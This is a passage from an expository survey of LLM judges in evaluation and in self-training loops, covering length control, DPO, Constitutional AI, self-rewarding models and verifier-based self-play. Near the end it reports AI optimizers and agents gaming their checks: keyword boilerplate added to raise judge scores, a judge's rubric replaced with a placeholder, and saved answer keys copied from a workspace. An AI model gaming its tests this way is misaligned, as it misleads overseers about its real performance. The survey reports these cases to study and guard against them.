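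The check also requires human labels on each model's answers, which cancels much of the saving from sharing. Sharing makes most sense when a developer has already confirmed that a judge treats several similar models alike and wants to evaluate them repeatedly. For a new and important comparison, labelling both models' answers and using PPI++ is safer. If J is close to zero for either model, the developer should find a better judge or rely on human labels.

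### Length-controlled win rates

Another approach is to correct a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, without measuring all of the judge's errors. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate against its own normal answers fell from 50% to 22.9% when it was told to be concise. The win rate rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

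Their solution is to predict the judge's verdicts with a logistic regression, which adds up the influences on a verdict and converts the total into a probability. For each instruction,

log-odds of a win = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term represents the model's general advantage over the baseline. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when the difference is large. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting all three, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. If a model's total log-odds are 0.6 and all of that comes from the length term, its win rate falls from 65% to 50%.

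Length control narrowed the baseline model's win-rate range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement was not quite statistically significant. Length control was less effective for some other models. An older GPT-4 still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8% depending on how much detail the prompt requested, a spread of 12.2 points compared with 13.8 (9.4% to 23.2%) before correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) similarly moved a Llama 3 8B model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the requested length.

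The method assumes that a model's longer answers aren't truly better than its shorter ones, except where the instruction term accounts for it. Someone can exploit this by cutting off a model's bad answers. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would have done well at full length. Dubois and colleagues used this trick to raise a model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty on large length terms, but the model still reached 12.2%.

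A fitted length term can be positive or negative, so unlike a fixed penalty for long answers, it can adapt to newer judges that mark padded answers down.

### What comparisons alone cannot show

It is tempting to use the same idea when ranking individual answers, by adding bias terms to the Bradley–Terry model that turns comparisons into ratings. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, published in July, prove that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for elaboration. Their model is

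log-odds that A beats B = r_A − r_B + c(x_A − x_B) + k

Here r is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's preference for elaboration, and k is its preference for the answer shown first. Now choose any number d, add dx to each answer's quality, and subtract d from c. Leaving out k, which doesn't change, the log-odds become

(r_A + dx_A) − (r_B + dx_B) + (c − d)(x_A − x_B)
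= r_A − r_B + c(x_A − x_B)

If a judge prefers an elaborated answer to a terse one 73% of the time, the elaborated answer may be better, or the two may be equally good and the judge may favor elaboration. Both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts, so no number of comparisons can show which is right. The evaluator can, however, separate a preference for the first answer from a difference in quality by showing the judge the same pair in both orders.

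Software usually still produces an estimate of c because it includes a prior, an assumption that favours small values for c and the quality ratings. The prior treats any part of an answer's apparent quality that is correlated with elaboration as bias. This is correct if elaboration is unrelated to quality, but not if better answers tend to be more elaborate. Length-controlled AlpacaEval avoids the exact problem in the proof by using one quality term for each model across many answers of different lengths. But it also relies on an assumption to decide how much of the effect of length is bias.

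To see when the correction helps, Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, so that they knew each answer's quality. They added elaboration with no new content to some answers, regardless of quality. Fifteen judges compared the answers, and the test was how many of the best five ended up in the top five:

| Judge | Best five found, uncorrected | Best five found, corrected |
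|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 12% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% |

The correction helped cheaper judges most and did not help the strongest ones, which already found all five without it. The results for individual judges are uncertain because some of the strongest judged only one set. The gains were statistically significant only for Llama and Qwen, which judged ten sets each. A simpler adjustment for length, made after the ratings were calculated, worked just as well.

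These gains also depended on the design, which made elaboration unrelated to quality. On a collection of news summaries where people gave longer summaries higher scores, the share of the best summaries found fell from 52% to 43% with the same correction. In simulations, the correction became harmful once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. An evaluator can't calculate this correlation without knowing the true quality of at least some answers.

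One remedy is therefore to obtain a few trusted labels, from people or a much stronger judge. Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with these labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted labels, this rule never allowed the correction when elaboration was a real sign of quality. But the rule was so cautious that when elaboration was irrelevant to quality, it allowed the correction only 34% of the time with ten labels and 59% with 40.

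The other remedy is to write a terse and an elaborated version of the same content and give both a single quality rating. When the judge compares them, the quality terms cancel, so the log-odds depend only on c and the order of presentation. Xu and colleagues varied c and measured how much the log-likelihood of the verdicts changed. A difference of about 2 is usually enough to rule out a value of c. When every version had its own quality rating, the log-likelihood did not change in any of the 48 sets of comparisons, even the largest, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. When the two versions shared a rating, it changed by 10.8 with eight pairs of versions and by 172.7 with 40 pairs.

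This method needs no human verdicts, but it requires the evaluator to write two versions with the same content. If the elaborated version explains something that the terse one leaves out, the judge may be right to prefer it, and the method will count a real improvement as bias.

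## What happens when a model is trained on its own judgements?

A judge's mistake in an evaluation produces a wrong score, which a developer can partly correct. In training, the same mistake changes the model, and the changed model may then make the next round of judgements. This loop has improved models over a few rounds, mostly by getting them to use abilities they already had. It is more dependable when something other than the model, such as a program that runs generated code, checks which answers are right.

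### From a label to a training signal

Most of these methods use preference pairs. A pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The InstructGPT method uses such pairs in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model r, which gives every answer a score, by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with scores instead of ratings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model π to maximise

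average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this training, and KL measures how far the new model has moved from it. The penalty keeps the new model's outputs close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The model that maximises the expression above has a known form:

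π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so calculating it is impractical, but solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the first formula gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

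−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))

Training with this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the implied preference is 50%. With β = 0.1, an implied preference of 90% requires the logarithms of the two ratios to differ by 22. If each answer is 200 tokens long, a change of 5% to 6% in the average token's probability is enough, upwards in the preferred answer and downwards in the rejected one.

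Rafailov and colleagues found that, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the two-step method at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

The loss does not depend on who chose the preferred answer, so a model's verdicts work as well as a person's. Wrong verdicts can have a large effect because each pair's influence is proportional to the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite of the labelled order. If the model correctly favours one answer by 90% to 10%, a label that reverses the order has nine times the weight of one that confirms it.

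### Constitutional AI

The first full case of a model labelling training data for its successor came before DPO. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without human labels of harmful answers. Instead, they wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution.

Bai and colleagues started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an invented app. The researchers then prompted it to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, choosing a principle at random for each round. People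 had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written the rest. The researchers then finetuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on helpful answers to ordinary requests.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Skipping the critiques made little difference for large models, but the researchers kept them partly because they made the process easier to inspect.

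In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model read both answers and one of the principles, then answered a multiple-choice question about which answer was less harmful. The probabilities it gave the two options became the label, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. These graded labels worked much better than yes-or-no ones. When the feedback model reasoned before answering, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

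"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes training a reward model on a language model's judgements of harmlessness, then using it for reinforcement learning, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The reward model also learned from 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, all labelled by people.

Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and only slightly less helpful. But the comparison favoured the new method, because these workers were told to prefer a refusal that explained itself to an evasive one, while most of the older human labels came from workers who had simply picked the less harmful answer, which rewarded evasion. The result is better evidence for the method's practical advantage that developers can change the standard by rewriting a principle instead of collecting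 new labels.

Anthropic has used versions of this method since 2023. In January 2026, it replaced Claude's list of standalone principles with a longer constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses this document to generate synthetic training data, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can use all of these to train future versions of Claude. It gave no figures for how much of Claude's training data comes from this process.

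### Self-rewarding models

In Constitutional AI, the reward model stays fixed while the assistant changes. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model do both jobs, so that better training might also produce a better judge. They started with M0, Meta's untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and trained three models in turn:

1. They trained M1 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grading examples, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.
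2. M1 wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one three times out of 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair. DPO on 3,964 such pairs turned M1 into M2.
3. M2 repeated the process, and DPO on 6,942 of its pairs produced M3.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | MT-Bench, out of 10 | Agreement with human rankings | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Answer length relative to M1 |
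|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.9% | 6.78 | 78.7% | 60.3 | 1.0 |
| M2 | 15.4% | 7.01 | 80.4% | 59.3 | 1.4 |
| M3 | 20.4% | 7.25 | 81.7% | 57.7 | 2.3 |

GPT-4 graded both of the benchmarks in the first two columns, and the win rate had no correction for length. M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's, and GPT-4 Turbo's judgements on the same benchmark are known to depend heavily on length, so longer answers probably account for some of the doubling in win rate. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and found a growing advantage for the later models. This is evidence that the models did improve, although people can prefer longer answers too.

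The benchmarks with fixed answers showed no such gains, and scores on school mathematics, science questions and factual recall fell slightly from M1 to M3. The researchers concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows, which agrees with the other evidence on models learning from their own outputs.

The model also got better at judging, although the later rounds contained no new grading examples. Most of the improvement came earlier, from human rankings. A model trained only on the 3,200 answers agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the grading examples raised this by 13.6 points, and the two self-rewarding rounds raised it by another 3 points.

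The process also relied on other models more than its name suggests. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model to help decide when to stop training.

A later experiment raises doubts about how consistent such a model's judgements are. A model trained with DPO can score a response in two ways. It can be prompted for a score, or its probabilities can be used to calculate an implied reward, β log(π/π_ref). Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three self-rewarding rounds on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The two methods disagreed about which response was better in 50% to 52% of new pairs, about what chance would produce, and in 48% to 50% of pairs the model had just trained on. At least one method must have been a poor guide to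 quality. Mistral is much smaller than the Llama model that Yuan and colleagues used, so the problem may be less severe in models that judge better. Zhou and colleagues improved the results by training the model to make the two methods agree and using only the pairs on which they did.

### Training the judge as well

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* relied on the model's judging to improve as a side effect of training. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains the judging directly by adding a third role, the meta-judge. The same model writes answers, judges them, and then, as meta-judge, compares its own judgements.

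The experiment began with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. For each prompt, the model wrote seven answers and judged each one 11 times. The researchers used the average scores to build preference pairs of answers, as before. To limit length, they paired the shortest high-scoring answer with the longest low-scoring one. To train the judge, they took the answer whose 11 scores varied most. The meta-judge compared the judgements of that answer in pairs, in both orders, and the best and worst judgements formed a preference pair.

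Over four rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same process without judge training reached 35.5%, so about three quarters of the gain didn't depend on the meta-judge. A GPT-4 model also graded Arena-Hard, a test with harder prompts, where the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without, a difference within the margin of error.

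It is unclear whether the model became a better judge. On 170 pairs of answers, the original model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time. After four rounds, agreement was 57.4% with judge training and 53.0% without it. With so few pairs, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last.

The meta-judge also developed a strong bias towards higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these choices raised the judge's average score for answers from the original Llama model from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although that model had not changed. Scores so close to the maximum leave little room to tell good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds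 and reported that the meta-judge's bias towards whichever judgement came first had prevented further improvement in the third.

### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to explain why such loops improve a model instead of leading to model collapse. Their paper, from January 2026, does not analyse a model prompted to grade answers. It defines the reward as the log-probability that the current model gives to an answer:

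r(x, y) = log π(y | x)

With this reward, the formula behind DPO shows what one ideal round does. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

If β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1:

| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 66% | 87% |
| B | 30% | 24% | 11% |
| C | 20% | 11% | 2% |

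The model becomes more certain of A whether or not A is correct. This is the sharpening described earlier for one round of self-training, repeated over several rounds. Sharpening helps if a model's most probable answer is usually its best one.

Real training uses a limited number of examples, so each round only approximates this step. Fu and colleagues measure the difficulty with a condition number, κ, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer. They prove that a single round can fail when κ is large compared with n, the number of examples. After T rounds, the chance that the model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

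(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

where κ₀ is the starting model's condition number, c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its top answer, and γ measures the smallest gap between a top answer and the runner-up. The second term shrinks quickly with more rounds. The researchers take this as the reason for the method's success, because the effect of a poor starting model fades away.

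That conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. The minimum c includes the starting model, so κ₀ is at most 1/c and the second term cannot exceed the first. Running more rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. A poor starting model also makes c low, which keeps the first term large however many rounds are run. The proof assumes that c and γ stay above zero and that the ideal model is one that training can reach.

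In this theory, a model succeeds when it is confident in its own top answer. The result helps explain how a loop can become stable instead of erratic, but it doesn't explain why people or GPT-4 preferred the later models in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

### When scores rise and quality does not

A judge's consistent errors matter most, as with classifiers trained on model-made labels, and a model may learn those errors more easily than the task. Over-optimization occurs when training keeps raising the judge's score after real quality has stopped improving. It is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once it is a target.

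*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system of three models. The first checked contracts for violations and explained its findings. The second, the judge, compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The third, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the first model's prompt to raise its score. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimizer added an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock passage containing them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the first model was no more precise at finding violations.

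The optimizer changed only a prompt, but preference training puts the same pressure on a model's parameters. If a judge slightly favours a reassuring phrase, it will pick the answer containing that phrase from several of similar quality, and DPO will make the phrase more common in the next round. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their assistant for too long. It answered a question about white supremacy correctly, then added boilerplate telling the user they were valued.

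A stock phrase stops affecting the ranking once every answer contains it, but an answer can always get longer. This may be why length kept growing in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* and why controlling it mattered so much in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. Self-preference is a smaller concern in these loops because all the competing answers come from the same model.

### Tasks that a program can check

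In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model invent and solve programming puzzles, with a Python interpreter checking the results. The process needs no human-written questions. The researchers supplied one trivial program as a starting example but noted that the model could have begun without it.

Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output. Take a program that reverses a word and adds its length, so that "cat" becomes "tac3". The model can face three kinds of puzzle:

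| Type | What the model sees | What it must find |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and "cat" | The output, "tac3" |
| Abduction | The program and "tac3" | An input that produces it |
| Induction | Several inputs and outputs, with a short description | A program that also works on hidden examples |

The interpreter first runs each proposed program to confirm that it works and gives the same output twice. A filter rejects programs that use certain risky software packages. The interpreter also checks the solutions, so a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward.

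The model also gets a reward for proposing useful puzzles. If it solves a puzzle in a share s of its attempts, the reward is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

A puzzle that the model solves in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, one it solves half the time earns 0.5, and one it always or never solves earns nothing. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to puzzles that the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

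They tested the method on two versions of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one general and one specialised in code. The table compares the results with those of other models based on Qwen2.5. The scores are averages over three programming tests and six mathematics tests:

| Model | Curated questions used in reinforcement learning | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
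| General Qwen, untuned | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General Qwen, Alibaba's own tuning | Not comparable | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| General Qwen, Absolute Zero | None | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| General Qwen, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Code Qwen, untuned | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Code Qwen, AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Code Qwen, Absolute Zero | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

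The model trained only on programming puzzles, so its large gains in mathematics are striking. But Alibaba's ordinary tuning also raised the general model's mathematics score by almost 10 points, so part of the gain may come from getting an untuned model to use what it had learned in pretraining.

Absolute Zero's main claim is that its best model beat the previous best, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points without curated data. But its model started from the code version, while Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general version. When both methods started from the general version, training on curated questions gave the better result. The evidence for Absolute Zero is stronger with the code version, where it clearly beat the models trained on curated questions.

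Larger code models gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion. An 8-billion-parameter Llama gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from an existing method that used curated questions. It also occasionally wrote reasoning that the researchers considered worrying, which checking the final answer does not prevent.

### Answers decided by vote

An interpreter can't check the answers to most questions, so *R-Zero* (2025) uses a majority vote instead. It starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger earns more reward when the Solver's repeated answers to the same question disagree. The Solver then trains on a filtered set of these questions, treating its own most common answer to each as correct. Three rounds raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 6.5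 points.

A vote adds no outside information. If the Solver gives the right answer to a question 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, extra votes make the wrong label more certain. The Challenger's reward makes such cases more likely, because it favours questions on which the Solver is unsure. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that the labels' accuracy, measured against a strong model such as GPT-4, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The questions had become harder, so the Solver hadn't necessarily become worse, but more than a third of its training answers were wrong by then. One of the developers acknowledged that keeping such a process stable over a long period was a fundamental problem.

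Several successors differ in how much they add from outside the model. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to find answers with a search tool, without any curated questions, and reports that they match or beat strong supervised agents. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that work with images. One copy of the model proposes a visual idea and questions about it, a second writes code that draws the image, and a third answers the questions. *LongZero* (October 2026) extends the approach to reasoning over long texts.

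*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (September 2026) saves computation by removing the need to train the Challenger. It still builds its labels from the Solver's own answers, so it doesn't solve the problem of confident mistakes. *G-Zero* (2026) addresses open-ended writing, where neither a program nor a vote can easily settle which answer is right, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role. Both rely again on a model's judgement, which brings back the risk of over-optimization.

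### Rubrics as rewards

For open-ended work, a rubric makes the model's opinion more specific. Yuan and colleagues' judge used a simple one, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Before any self-rewarding training, a model using this prompt put 65.1% of answer pairs in the same order as people did. With a different prompt that described five overall levels of quality, the figure was only 26.6%. That is far below chance, so the model probably gave many pairs tied scores, which are useless for preference training.

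Longer rubrics, like those of HealthBench, can provide a reward directly. A common method is to sample several answers to the same prompt, score them, and compare each score with the group's average. If four answers score 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 0.6. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely, and leaves the second about as likely as before. Only differences within the group matter, so a judge that is equally lenient with every answer doesn't distort the training.

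A model can still over-optimize a rubric in two ways. First, it may neglect anything the criteria leave out. If a medical rubric rewards each relevant warning and has no criterion for length, the model scores highest by listing every warning that could apply. Second, the judge may misapply a criterion. A penalty for invented facts works only when the judge detects them, so training may reduce obvious inventions and leave the plausible ones.

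Rewriting the rubric may not help much. Wahi tried to make a model judge of code quality agree with reference scores for 54 software directories. Over four rounds, Wahi clarified definitions, capped scores for known defects, and added checks, but exact agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than at the start. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score, with no change to the rubric, raised agreement to 51.9%. That is only three more matches than the original prompt produced, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 directories. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that rewriting a rubric can fail than that asking for reasons first will work.

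### Fixed checks around a judge

Wahi's proposed remedy is to make the judge's verdicts advisory, so that deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same input, can overrule its approval. Self-improving agents still need a model's judgement on matters that no simple rule can settle.

The proposal grew out of failures in production systems:

- One optimizer replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable to the scoring program, which gave everything a default score of 3. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system accepted the change.
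- Some agents found saved answer keys in their workspace and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in one test, compared with 68.1% once the files were out of reach.
- A data-processing fault had reversed some human labels. The optimizer responded by deleting correct rules about tax clauses from an agent's prompt, because following them now counted as a mistake.

Wahi's system runs tests in a closed environment and prevents any single model from both proposing a change and applying it. Fixed rules limit the size of each edit and confirm that the new prompt still produces output in the right format. Some test cases stay hidden from the optimizer, and others are impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. Over about 50 rounds of optimization, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, including one that had lowered a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

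These are sensible precautions, and most take little effort. But 6 of the 13 interventions came from a rule that reverses any change that lowers the pass rate, and in many of the tests a model judge decides what passes, so the fixed rule still depends on a judge's opinion. The stock passage full of keywords would have satisfied this rule because it raised the pass rate. Wahi adds limits on what an edit may contain to catch such tricks, but lists three kinds of judging error that have no mechanical remedy. In one of them, the judge failed an agent for not flagging a stray semicolon, even though the agent had found an illegal three-year contract term.
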